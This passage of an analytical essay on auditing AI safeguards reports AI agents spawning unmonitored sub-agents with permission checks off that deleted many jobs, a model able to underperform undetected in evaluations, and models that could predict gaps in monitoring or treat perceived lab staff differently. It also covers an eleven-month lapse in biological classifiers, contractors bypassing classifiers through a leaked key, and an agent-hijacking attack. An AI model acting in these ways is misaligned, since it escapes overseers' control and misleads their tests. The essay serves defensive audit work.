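One of its supporting claims is also weaker now. The safety case needs the model to behave in testing as it does in use, and the argument in 2025 was that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety tests. OpenAI now reports that Astra can deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers push it to. Like the results on evading monitors, this comes from adversarial tests, but a developer making the 2025 argument today would need new evidence.

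The estimate holds only while the safeguards stay switched on. The safety case relies on the developer's own procedures to keep them on, and on the judgement that no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. It barely covers the possibility that a developer leaves a product unprotected by mistake.

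## Did the safeguards run on all the traffic they were meant to cover?

Anthropic made a mistake of that kind in May 2025 and did not correct it for eleven months. It disclosed the mistake in its risk report of 14 August 2026. According to The Next Web, the blocking biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the model. They generated around 133 million exchanges.

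The cause was a configuration flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use. The flag switched off both blocking and logging on the contractors' traffic, so nothing the classifiers might have caught reached a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors lacked screening that could stop even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat models. Anthropic thinks a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for instance as a red teamer.

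The gap seems to have been a failure of both operation and design. The flag applied to traffic it was not meant for, and Anthropic concedes that its February risk report did not consider the platforms as a source of risk.

### What the later review could find

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors and its own staff had sent through the platforms in those months and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, or about nine for every million exchanges. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and that all but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

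That leaves 348 red-teaming transcripts that the staff did not read. If none of the 30 they sampled was concerning, then at 95 per cent confidence up to about one in ten of the whole group, or roughly 35 transcripts, could still be. The staff should have read this group more closely, because a malicious contractor hired as a red teamer would also have left traces there.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were too short to give the sustained help it worries about. But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 contractors is an average of about 2,700 each. Someone could have spread a project over dozens of short conversations, and a review of single transcripts might not connect them. Grouping the transcripts by contractor would test Anthropic's argument directly.

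The discovery led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk its models posed in February slightly, from very low to low. Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar gaps exist, which thezvi thinks is the right concern. If someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, he thinks there would be a good chance that they had used a route the classifiers didn't cover, rather than a jailbreak.

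A rough calculation supports that worry. If one such gap opens each year and the developer takes eleven months to notice it, an average of about 0.9 gaps are open at any time. If the developer noticed each gap within a day, the average would be about 0.003. The developer may not be able to prevent every misapplied flag, but it has a lot of control over how long one lasts.

### Other lapses that Anthropic has reported

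Anthropic's policy page also lists cases where the company failed to follow its own rules. These concern evaluations rather than live safeguards, so a developer could avoid every failure of this kind and still have a classifier switched off. The October 2024 review that recorded the missed deadline also found that some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason in steps. Tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic concluded that it needed to track its compliance better.

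*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the August risk report, describes a relevant case in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's automated monitoring did not cover that employee's use. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents, also unmonitored, with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

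In April 2026, a few contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key. For roughly two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. In a third case, which thezvi quotes, filters that should have kept certain research transcripts out of training data were misconfigured for several generations of models.

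None of these three failures was found by a routine check that the control was running. The agents were noticed because of the deleted jobs, an outsider told Anthropic about the API key, and staff found the broken filters while looking into a model's odd behaviour. The Next Web says no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, but that isn't evidence that rivals have fewer gaps. Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly to get other developers to look for the same ones.

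### Tests that could have found the gap

In the simplest test, the developer lists every route by which a request can reach a model, counts the exchanges served on each, and compares that count with the number of classifier scores in the log. In the table, the contractor row uses Anthropic's approximate volume of 400,000 exchanges a day, and all other figures are invented.

| Route | Exchanges served in a day | Classifier scores logged | Share unscored |
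|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | 62,000,000 | 61,990,000 | 0.02% |
| API | 30,000,000 | 29,990,000 | 0.03% |
| Partner's cloud service | 7,600,000 | 7,590,000 | 0.13% |
| Contractor platforms | 400,000 | 0 | 100% |
| **All routes** | **100,000,000** | **99,570,000** | **0.43%** |

The contractor row rules out lost log entries as the explanation for the missing 0.43 per cent, but a reader could not tell this from the bottom row alone. The comparison therefore depends on the contractor route being listed, and a list drawn up by the safeguards team may omit the same routes that the safeguards miss. The count of exchanges should come from a separate source, such as billing or records of computing time, because every answer uses computing power whether or not a classifier reads it.

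Watching for changes in the flag rate would not have helped here, because the rate on the contractor platforms was zero from the first day. This method works well when a classifier deteriorates.

The developer can also send harmless marked inputs down every route. Antivirus companies have long done something similar by agreeing to treat a harmless string of characters, the EICAR test file, as a virus, so that customers can check that a scanner is running without handling a real virus. A developer could have its classifiers react to a marker phrase in the same way. It should add a few requests that the trained classifier ought to block, because a special rule for the marker might keep working after the trained classifier has failed. The tester then checks that each input was blocked, was logged and reached the review queue. In May 2025, such an input typed into a contractor's window would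 have received an answer instead of being blocked.

The tester needs an ordinary account on each route, because a staff account may not have the same exemptions as a customer's. Detecting a failure that affects only some servers takes more tests. If 2 per cent of a route's servers skip the classifier, one test a day will reach one of them about every 50 days on average, while 149 tests a day have a 95 per cent chance of reaching at least one that day.

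Comparing live settings with approved ones would catch a flag that somebody switched on without permission. The assessor needs the history of changes as well as the current settings, since a setting that is right on the day of the audit may have been wrong in August. The comparison would have missed the problem if someone had approved the internal-use flag for the feedback platforms, reasoning that contractors do internal work, because the live and approved settings would have matched.

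Anthropic is now building preventive controls on settings, to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its standard ones. These controls would still need testing, but they remove some opportunities for the same mistake.

Developers also grant some exemptions on purpose. In 2024, Anthropic planned to loosen these safeguards only after judging a partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of its work, and this vetting was meant to make up for the lost protection. The contractors had the looser safeguards without Anthropic's vetting. It is better for an assessor to start from the traffic that ran without a classifier and ask who approved each account than to start from a list of approved exemptions. With the list, an assessor could check that each exemption had an owner, a reason and an expiry date, but would not find people who had never been on it.

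An account that is exempt from blocking can still be logged. If the classifiers had scored the contractors' traffic without blocking it, even a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would have produced about 400 log entries a day, and somebody would probably have asked why the contractors were getting answers.

### How many items to check

The assessor should check every exchange if a computer can match each one with its classifier score, and use samples where records are incomplete or checks need human judgement. If a random sample of 59 contains no failures, the assessor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 5 per cent (0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05). This is the same arithmetic as for failed attacks.

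Auditors often accept that level of precision, but it is very coarse for a safeguard. The table shows how often such a sample would miss a gap.

| Share of traffic that skips the classifier | Chance that 59 random items miss the gap | Items needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 30% | 149 |
| 0.4% | 79% | 748 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 2,995 |

These figures assume the assessor draws the items from all traffic. If the assessor draws them from the classifier's log, the chance of missing the gap is 100 per cent in every row, because an exchange that skipped the classifier has no entry in the log. For the same reason, a financial auditor who suspects that a company has left sales out of its ledger starts from the delivery notes rather than the ledger.

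Sampling each route separately also helps. In the invented day above, the contractor platforms carry 0.4 per cent of the traffic, so a sample of 59 items from all routes together would miss them about four times in five. But nothing on those platforms was scored, so a single item drawn from them would have been enough to find the gap.

Detecting short outages that affect every route requires a sample spread over the whole period. If all the classifiers stop for three days in six months, about 1.7 per cent of the traffic goes unscored, and a random sample of 59 items has a 37 per cent chance of missing the outage. A daily comparison of counts would reveal it at once.

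If one exchange in a sample of 59 was never scored, the assessor should find the cause and count the other exchanges it affected, not just report the failure rate. Exchanges that skip a classifier usually share a cause, such as a flag or an old software version, whereas the classifier's ordinary misses are scattered.

### Monitors that read only part of the traffic

Some safeguards are not meant to cover all traffic. An appendix to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how the company monitors internal use of its own models, mainly for misconduct by the model. Claude models read the logged traffic afterwards. The rates below come from the report, and the last column is calculated from them, assuming the system picks each exchange independently. A scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

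| Internal traffic | Share monitored | Chance of reading at least one of 100 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Extended-thinking answers from common agent scaffolds | All | 100% |
| Potentially impactful tool calls from common coding scaffolds | 25% | Almost 100% |
| Extended-thinking answers with signs of tool use | 5% | 99% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 18% |
| All other traffic | 0.02%, not consistently | 2% |

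At a sampling rate of 0.2 per cent, an episode needs about 1,500 exchanges before the monitor has a 95 per cent chance of reading any of it. If the system sampled whole sessions instead of single exchanges, the chance would be 0.2 per cent whatever the session's length. According to the blog, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment risk all occurred in traffic sampled at this rate.

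After an exchange is read, a second stage filters out false alarms, and about 50 cases a week reach human researchers. thezvi notes that this filter cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but that it also discarded most of the true positives in two of Anthropic's tests. He could accept this if the losses were random, because repeated misconduct would still show up eventually. If the losses were predictable, a model could exploit the pattern to avoid detection.

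Anthropic acknowledges that a model with enough situational awareness could in principle predict some of the gaps in coverage, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. It withheld the details from the public version. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system and found several more weaknesses, though Anthropic already knew of worse ones. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended the monitoring to most, but not all, other internal use of agents.

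thezvi objects most to traffic that nobody ever reads, such as steps in which the model calls no tools. Anthropic leaves these out on the theory that they can do no harm. He would give every output some small random chance of review. This seems right, and it has a second advantage for an assessor, who can estimate the rate of misconduct only in traffic that had some chance of selection.

### Counting the cases nobody caught

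A classifier can score every exchange and still let harmful ones through. Unlike unscored exchanges, these look the same in the log as harmless ones, so nobody can count them without reading the exchanges.

If one unflagged exchange in a million is harmful, a random sample needs about three million exchanges for a 95 per cent chance of including a harmful one. A reviewer who judges 200 exchanges a day would need 15,000 working days, or about 65 years, to read them all. Estimating the classifier's recall would require finding many harmful exchanges.

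Developers therefore use another model to pick out what people should read, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 5. That reduced 133 million exchanges to 1,197 transcripts, but reviewers would not see any harmful exchanges that Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Anthropic could measure how often Sonnet 5 misses such material by planting known harmful conversations in the archive and counting how many it flags, although planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones.

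Another approach uses two detectors that work separately on the same traffic. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose the classifier finds 80 confirmed cases of misuse in a month and investigators working from user reports find 60, with 40 cases on both lists. The investigators found half of the classifier's 80 cases. If they also found half of all cases, their 60 imply a total of 120:

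total ≈ (80 × 60) / 40 = 120

The two lists contain 100 different cases (80 + 60 − 40) out of an estimated total of 120, so about 20 are missing from both. The classifier's estimated recall is 80 out of 120, or 67 per cent. Chance variation in the size of the overlap alone gives a range of roughly 105 to 135 for the total.

The estimate assumes independence, meaning that the investigators are equally likely to find a case whether or not the classifier caught it. This assumption often fails. Suppose there were 200 cases, of which 80 were so well disguised that neither the classifier nor the investigators could find them. Of the other 120, the classifier might still find 80 and the investigators 60, with 40 found by both, as before. The estimate would still be 120 cases, but the classifier's true recall would be 40 per cent.

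Two classifiers trained on similar examples tend to make the estimated total too low, because they miss the same disguised requests. The estimate will be too high if the detectors specialise in different things, for example if the classifier mostly catches requests in English and the investigators mostly work on other languages, because few cases will be found by both. User reports, tips from other companies and police enquiries are better second detectors than another language model, because they arise from the consequences of misuse rather than its wording. They still miss some of the same misuse as a classifier, so an assessor is safer treating the result as a probable minimum.

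Anthropic could not have made this estimate for its contractors from existing records, because the flag that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so there was no first list. Anthropic would have had to run the original classifiers over the old transcripts and compare their flags with Sonnet 5's, and two language models are a poor pair for this estimate.

### Delays, decisions and deleted logs

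A flag reduces harm only if somebody acts on it. If 1,100 flags arrive each day and reviewers can clear 1,000, the backlog reaches 9,000 after 90 days. A new flag then waits nine days if reviewers take them in order. That delay may be tolerable for a weapons project that lasts months, but an attacker who wants an exploit to use against a hospital will have finished on the first evening, before anyone reviews the flag.

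Average review times can hide a backlog. If reviewers close 90 of 100 cases within a day and leave the ten hardest open for a month, the average for closed cases is still under a day. An assessor should also ask for the ages of the open cases and the longest delays among cases that turned out to be real.

Reviewers' decisions need checking, especially dismissals, because a customer who loses an account by mistake may complain, but nobody complains when a flag is wrongly dismissed. The assessor can have a second reviewer re-review a random sample of dismissed flags without seeing the original decisions. A sample of 59 is weak evidence here. If it contains no errors, the error rate is probably below 5 per cent, but that could still mean nearly 500 wrong dismissals out of 10,000.

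Planting known cases in the queue gives more information for the same effort. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted cases, their estimated catch rate for similar cases is about 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 78 to 97 per cent. The reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted, and the developer should exclude those cases when counting real misuse.

The assessor can take a sample of confirmed misuse cases and check whether each user lost access. A reviewer may have recorded a ban that never took effect, or one that closed the user's app account but left an API key working. The relevant response time runs from the first harmful exchange until the user lost all access, and it can be much longer than the time the reviewer spent on the case.

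All of these checks depend on records. Anthropic could review its contractors' conversations because it still had the transcripts. If it had kept them for only 30 days, the review would have covered about 12 million of the 133 million exchanges. The company is now moving towards 30-day retention for its most capable models. This is an increase for some customers, who had arrangements under which it kept nothing. Anthropic argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests, and says it has caught several by looking at requests together, including some that used a stolen key against the key's owner. The blogger accepts the security argument but expects some heavily regulated customers to leave as a result.

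Keeping transcripts for thirty days is enough to detect many campaigns but not to audit a six-month period in July, because the January transcripts will have been deleted. One solution is to test every month. Another is to delete the text on schedule but keep a short record of each exchange, with its route, the account's exemptions, the classifier version, the score and what happened next. This record reveals much less about customers than their conversations would, but it is still sensitive because it shows who triggered a biological weapons classifier and when. An assessor in July could use it to find every January exchange that has no score, but not to check whether the existing scores were right.

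## What remains of a finding after the model is updated?

By July the developer may also have replaced the classifier that gave those January scores, so even a careful test of the old classifier would describe something no longer in use. Financial auditors face a milder version of this problem when a company relies on software, and the PCAOB allows them a shortcut called benchmarking. An entirely automated control isn't subject to human lapses. If an auditor has tested one before and can verify that nobody has changed it since, the auditor may conclude that it still works without repeating the previous year's specific tests.

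Those earlier tests are the baseline, which the auditor has to re-establish from time to time, though AS 2201 sets no interval. The consultancy Protiviti (2022) says three years is generally appropriate, or sooner if the company significantly reconfigures the software. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major AI model releases at roughly 110 days, so a three-year-old baseline would be about ten releases out of date.

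### When an auditor can rely on last year's tests

Benchmarking requires the company to control who can change its programs and the auditor to keep testing those controls. The benchmarked control should correspond to a defined program that seldom changes, and a reliable record, such as a list of compilation dates, should show that the version in service is the one the auditor tested. The program's tables and settings matter too, because software that calculates interest correctly will still produce wrong amounts if somebody corrupts its table of rates.

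A developer can meet the record-keeping premise quite easily for classifiers by logging a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the classifier's file, beside every score. If two hashes match, the weights are the same. Refusal training is harder to track because it isn't a separate program. A model's refusals come from the same weights as its coding and poetry, so training meant to improve its coding can change what it refuses.

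Carrying a baseline forward also assumes that software that holds one $12,000 payment for a second approval will hold the next one. A classifier may catch one request and miss a paraphrase of it, so its baseline only estimates how it performs on the set of requests tested. An auditor who reuses that estimate still has no evidence about requests the set left out.

A classifier can become less effective even if its fingerprint hasn't changed. The PCAOB gives the example of a control designed on the assumption that a file contains only positive amounts, which stops working once negative amounts appear. Similarly, a new jailbreak posted on a public forum can make an unchanged classifier less effective.

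Benchmarking works especially well for purchased software whose vendor does not let customers alter the code. Customers cannot alter a hosted model either, but its vendor can and does change it. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether models would try to persuade people on harmful topics. Google changed the available version of Gemini 2.5 Pro twice while the researchers were designing the test, with releases on 25 March, 6 May and 17 June. Rates of refusal and attempted persuasion shifted between versions. On physical violence, the June version's rate of attempted persuasion was about 50 percentage points lower than that of the earlier versions, so a finding from March would have greatly overstated it.

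### Which evidence each change undermines

Most updates undermine only part of the earlier evidence. In the table, "system prompt" means the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message.

| What changes | Earlier evidence that no longer holds | Earlier evidence that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Refusal rates, probe results, expert hours to a jailbreak | An input classifier's recall on fixed prompts |
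| Classifier | Recall, false positive rate, expert hours to a jailbreak | Refusal rates of the model alone |
| Threshold | Recall and false positive rate | The scores themselves |
| System prompt | Refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests | An input classifier's recall on fixed prompts |
| Routing | Coverage counts, assumptions about which model answers | Recall on traffic that reaches the classifier |
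| Tools | The map of routes to harm | Tests of plain conversation |
| User population | False positive rate, share of flags that are correct | Recall on the test set |
| Attackers' knowledge | Expert hours to a jailbreak, recall on real attacks | Coverage counts |

A developer should record the score for every test prompt as well as whether the prompt was blocked. If the developer later moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, an assessor can use the old scores to recalculate recall in seconds. If the developer recorded only which prompts were blocked, someone would have to run the test again.

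A routing change can affect how well a safeguard works even when every classifier works as before. If Anthropic sent Fable 5's flagged biology requests to a stronger model than it does now, the classifier's recall would stay the same, but users could get more help from each flagged request.

A few words in a prompt can change a model's behaviour without new training. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a system that proposes and tests changes to the safeguards around an existing model, in this case Claude Haiku 4.5. One change added an instruction not to use general concerns about legality or terms of service as grounds for refusing requests outside the listed categories of harm. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 33.3 to 26.7 per cent, while unsafe behaviour stayed at 1.1 per cent.

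Updating a model can make it refuse more or less often. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares eight older and newer releases. The newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors, while the newer Qwen model refused more often. Fewer refusals may be an improvement if the earlier model was refusing requests it should have answered, so an assessor also has to check how harmful the answers are.

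Results for models acting as agents are easier to interpret. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested predecessor and successor models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misconduct rose by 22.8 percentage points from one Grok model to the next and by 14.9 points between two GPT models. In three other families, the successors did less severe harm. Forty scenarios are too few to detect small changes, but they are enough to show that a predecessor's good results do not always hold for its successor.

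Updating a model also invalidates earlier tests of any probe that uses its activations, because the same activations may represent something different in the new model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers can often retrain a probe quickly, but the retrained probe is a new classifier and needs its own test. In a two-stage system like Anthropic's, a badly retrained probe could let harmful exchanges through even if the larger classifier is unchanged.

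An update can strengthen one safeguard and weaken another. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than its predecessor's, although the new model was more resistant to jailbreaks.

### Testing both versions on the same prompts

In a regression test, the developer runs the old and new versions on the same inputs to find out what got worse. Suppose it tests two versions of a classifier on 2,000 harmful prompts. The old version blocks 1,960 (98 per cent) and the new one blocks 1,940 (97 per cent).

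| | New version blocks | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version blocks** | 1,930 | 30 | 1,960 |
| **Old version misses** | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **Total** | 1,940 | 60 | 2,000 |

Testing both versions on the same 2,000 prompts ensures that neither gets an easier set by chance. Only 40 prompts had different results, and if the update made the classifier neither better nor worse overall, each of those changes was equally likely to go either way. A split as uneven as 30 to 10 would then occur only about one time in 450. An assessor who saw only the two totals might attribute the drop to luck, because two equally good classifiers tested on separate random sets of 2,000 prompts would differ by at least this much about one time in 23.

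The paired test also gives the assessor 30 newly missed prompts to read. If 24 of them are in Portuguese, the developer can start by investigating how the safeguard handles Portuguese.

An update can leave overall recall unchanged and still cause a more serious problem than this one-point drop. Suppose the new version also blocks 1,960 prompts, but misses 25 that the old version blocked and blocks 25 that the old version missed. Of the 25 it now misses, 22 are among the 100 prompts about hospital systems. The old version blocked 98 of those 100, and the new one blocks 76. Overall recall is still 98 per cent, so a developer that approved updates on that figure alone would release this version. But someone who wants to attack a hospital would now get nearly one request in four past the classifier, up from one in 50.

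If the test covers the model's own refusals, some of the changes will be noise, because the model's answers are partly random. The developer can estimate how much by running the old version twice. The developer also has to match the prompts row by row. In *Enmo Safety*, an automatic check rejected updates that increased unsafe behaviour on a test set of about 90 items. It initially rejected the useful clause described above because a platform error had lost one row, and one failure in 89 counted as an increase on one in 90. The check eventually accepted two of eight candidate versions. A check this strict will sometimes reject a good update by chance, but this usually only causes a delay.

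OpenAI uses regression tests to check that Astra resists jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, and it also ran new rounds of automated attacks. Both are necessary. Developers often train on known jailbreaks, so a new version may block all the old attacks without resisting new ones any better. Withholding part of the regression set from the people who train the classifier would make a pass more convincing.

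### Findings that lapse

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that audit findings should state the conditions under which they are valid, such as the model version, safety configuration and deployment pathway, and lapse automatically when the key ones no longer hold. A material change would lead to a flag or a lower rating until someone had reviewed it. Developers would also warn their auditors of changes in advance.

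With invented figures, such a finding could read:

> On 1 March the classifier blocked at least 95 per cent of the test prompts. This finding holds while the classifier's fingerprint and the model version stay the same, the threshold is no higher than 0.5, and no universal jailbreak has been public for more than five days. It lapses on 30 June in any case.

A computer can check the fingerprint, version and threshold every minute. The finding still needs an end date because some attackers keep their jailbreaks private, so a computer cannot check what attackers know.

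Deciding which changes are material is difficult. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on an equivalent for AI. If every edit to a system prompt cancelled the finding, a developer that edited its prompt weekly would rarely have a valid finding. But if the finding lapsed only when the model was replaced, it would stay in force even after a prompt change that had a large effect on refusals.

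A developer and its auditor could agree in advance that a finding carries over when the new version passes a regression test. They should compare each version with the original baseline as well as with the version before it. Suppose the test allows recall to fall by up to 0.5 percentage points per update. Ten updates that each lose 0.4 points would all pass, yet recall would fall from 98 to 94 per cent, below the 95 per cent in the finding.

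Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report included something close to validity conditions. The company committed to monitoring public jailbreaks, leaked credentials, changes to its threat models and differences in how its safeguards performed across products, among other things. If it learned of a change that could materially weaken its argument, its Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The officer would also review these matters before Anthropic deployed a significantly different model, put an existing model on a new kind of product or offered a new form of access such as fine-tuning. Anthropic also committed to reassessing the whole argument at least once a year.

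These requirements cover many of the changes in the first table, but they contain no numbers, so two people could disagree about whether a change was meaningful. The 30-day deadline is also long, given the argument that a highly effective public jailbreak is expected to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. One jailbreak left open for 30 days would use up the allowance for 150 to 300 days. Anthropic expected to fix many jailbreaks much sooner, but the deadline did not require it to.

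The 30 days also start only when Anthropic learns of the change. In the same report, Anthropic promised to keep an inventory of its deployed models and assess whether it could still provide classifiers on each product. The eleven-month gap on the contractor platforms began that month, so either the inventory left out those platforms or nobody checked them properly.

### How often to test again

Gomez and colleagues compare four ways of timing internal audits. The last column of the table is based on their figure of a major release every 110 days and on the assumption that each scheduled audit takes one day.

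| Timing | Where it fits best | Effect with a new model every 110 days |
|---|---|---|
| Annual | Governance and stable systems | About seven in ten models have a successor before any audit |
| Quarterly | The highest-risk areas, or follow-up after a serious incident | Every model gets an audit, after about 46 days on average |
| Event-driven, taking 6–8 weeks | Incidents and unexpected changes | The report arrives 40 to 50 per cent of the way to the next model |
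| Continuous | Controls that a computer can check | Alerts arrive almost at once, but only for what the software measures |

Annual audits are standard for high-risk areas in other industries, but quarterly audits are rare because a formal audit can take several weeks and demands a lot of time from the staff under review. Some of those staff would otherwise be working on safety, and Gomez and colleagues warn of "assurance fatigue". Continuous auditing spares staff many document requests, but it is expensive to build, and the auditing software must also be audited.

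An annual cycle looks slow for classifiers and models, judging by the dates in 2026. Anthropic mentions three generations of production classifiers between April and September in its account of its bounty testing, so an audit of the first could have been two generations out of date within six months. An event-driven review that started when OpenAI released Astra on 3 September would finish between 15 and 29 October, and the AI Security Institute has already tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

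Threats can change just as quickly. Gomez and colleagues point out that in August 2025 Anthropic said people were closely directing the cyber attacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. An annual audit, even one required by law, could have missed that change for most of a year.

Repeated testing is practical only if most of it is automatic. Anthropic found in 2025 that evaluating a newly retrained classifier took one to two hours, so a developer could do it after every update. Expert attacks are far more expensive. Anthropic's top bounty of $26,000 equals $520 an hour for a jailbreak that takes 50 hours to find. At that rate, ten experts working 50 hours each would cost $260,000, or about $860,000 a year with a new model every 110 days. A large developer can afford this, but repeating it after weekly classifier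 updates would cost about $13.5 million a year and take 26,000 hours of scarce expert time.

Brundage and colleagues would time each check according to how fast its subject changes. Software would continuously check settings and model behaviour, a new release or serious incident would trigger a review, and auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but the need for experts should not be judged from automated tests, because these contain only known attacks. Experts should therefore carry out some attacks on unannounced dates, whether or not anything seems to have changed.

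The assessor can also examine how the developer handles updates, much as a financial auditor who uses benchmarking keeps testing the controls over program changes. Suppose a developer deployed 40 versions of its classifiers in six months. The assessor can collect every fingerprint from the traffic logs and look for a regression test of the same version, dated before that version first appears in the logs, with a result within the agreed limits and the name of the person who approved it. If two versions have no earlier test, they may have been urgent repairs for a public jailbreak, but they should still have been tested soon afterwards. A clean result for all 40 gives some reason to expect that the developer will test version 41 before using it, provided the procedure and the people who run it stay the same, but it does not establish that version 41 works.

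## Who carries out the assessment, and what must they be able to see?

An outsider normally sees none of the records needed to check those 40 classifier versions. The table lists what an assessor needs to answer each of the three questions, and how much of each question someone with an ordinary account can answer without the developer's help.

| Question | Evidence the assessor needs | What an outsider can do alone |
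|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Threat models, the level of risk the developer accepts, the harms it left out and its reasons | Criticise the published objective |
| Design | The classifier's written policy, a sample of training labels, scores for every test prompt, versions with layers switched off | Attack the complete system and count wrongful refusals |
| Operation | Live settings and their history, classifier logs, a separate count of traffic, exemption records, interviews with engineers | Send test inputs on the routes open to the public |

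Interviews matter most for assessing whether a safeguard operates effectively, because an engineer may remember a temporary exemption that nobody documented. They also help in assessing its purpose, since a policy may omit chemical weapons without a recorded reason.

### From the safety team to government institutes

The developer's own safety team can see everything in the table and can fix a fault the same day. Nobody else is likely to run tests every hour or after every update. But the team probably helped to choose the threat model and list the routes to the model, so its tests may miss any threat or route it overlooked then. Anthropic's February risk report, which the company produced itself, overlooked the contractor platforms.

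Internal audit is a separate function that reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it checks. Gomez and colleagues consider whether an AI developer should staff it with its own employees, an outside firm, or a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists. They find that the mixed arrangement makes it easier to restrict the most sensitive material to a few people while keeping some independence. They also sort the information auditors might need into four kinds: structural (policies and organisation charts), procedural (internal reports and control designs), operational (including interviews and incident records) and technical (including logs, code and monitoring systems). An auditor who saw only policies and control designs could say a good deal about purpose and something about design, but could not tell whether a classifier was running.

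The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) separates three jobs that outside evaluators do, which are confirming the developer's own tests, testing its claims by different methods, and supplying expertise it lacks. Confirmation can mean rerunning tests, reviewing whether they measure what they should, or following the whole argument from the results to the decision to release. METR (2025) reviewed the methods OpenAI used to test its gpt-oss models and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, and METR believes it at least partly addressed the six most urgent. One of those led OpenAI to rerun every model on a corrected biology test, because an earlier version had overestimated performance. The review covered tests of the models' capabilities rather than their safeguards, but the same approach would suit a classifier's test set. It would not have found the programming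 error in Anthropic's prototype classifier because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, a review of methods cannot catch mistakes that emerge only when somebody runs the system.

Government institutes can bring classified knowledge that a developer lacks, and they don't depend on the developer for fees. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes tests by CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on websites for its user. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws but at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, which worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. Testing each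 layer separately might well have missed the combined attack. But CAISI tested the product under a voluntary agreement, so it depended on OpenAI's cooperation for early access.

Assessors sometimes need to keep their test prompts from the developer too. A developer that sees the prompts could train its classifier on them, and a government's prompts might be secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot, run by Google and the auditing institute AVERI, in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts.

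The model may also behave differently depending on who is assessing it. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit research lab, kept the tasks the same but varied who the model thought it was talking to. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer supposed AI lab employees more cautiously. Some older models mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not. An assessor should therefore run some tests from accounts that look like ordinary users' accounts.

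### Auditing the model, the system and the governance

Gomez and colleagues divide internal audits into three levels. A model-level audit examines how the model behaves and how reliably its classifiers block harmful content. A system-level audit covers what surrounds the model, such as access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response. A governance-level audit looks at who may approve a release, override a control or escalate a concern.

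In Anthropic's case, a model-level audit in June 2025 could have confirmed that the biological classifiers had high recall without revealing that the contractors' traffic never reached them. A system-level audit could have found that gap. At the governance level, an auditor could have asked who was allowed to apply the internal-use flag and whether anyone reviewed that decision.

Gomez and colleagues rate model-level audits high on cost, disruption to releases and how fast the findings go out of date. They rate system-level audits medium on all three, because logging and access controls change more slowly than models, and they rate governance-level audits low. The low rating for governance-level audits seems too low for a company whose safety policy had five versions in six months.

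They expect a combined audit to be the most durable, because a control at one level can reveal or make up for a failure at another. Detecting or making up for the failure would have been harder in Anthropic's case, because the same flag had also disabled the logs.

### Four levels of assurance for one claim

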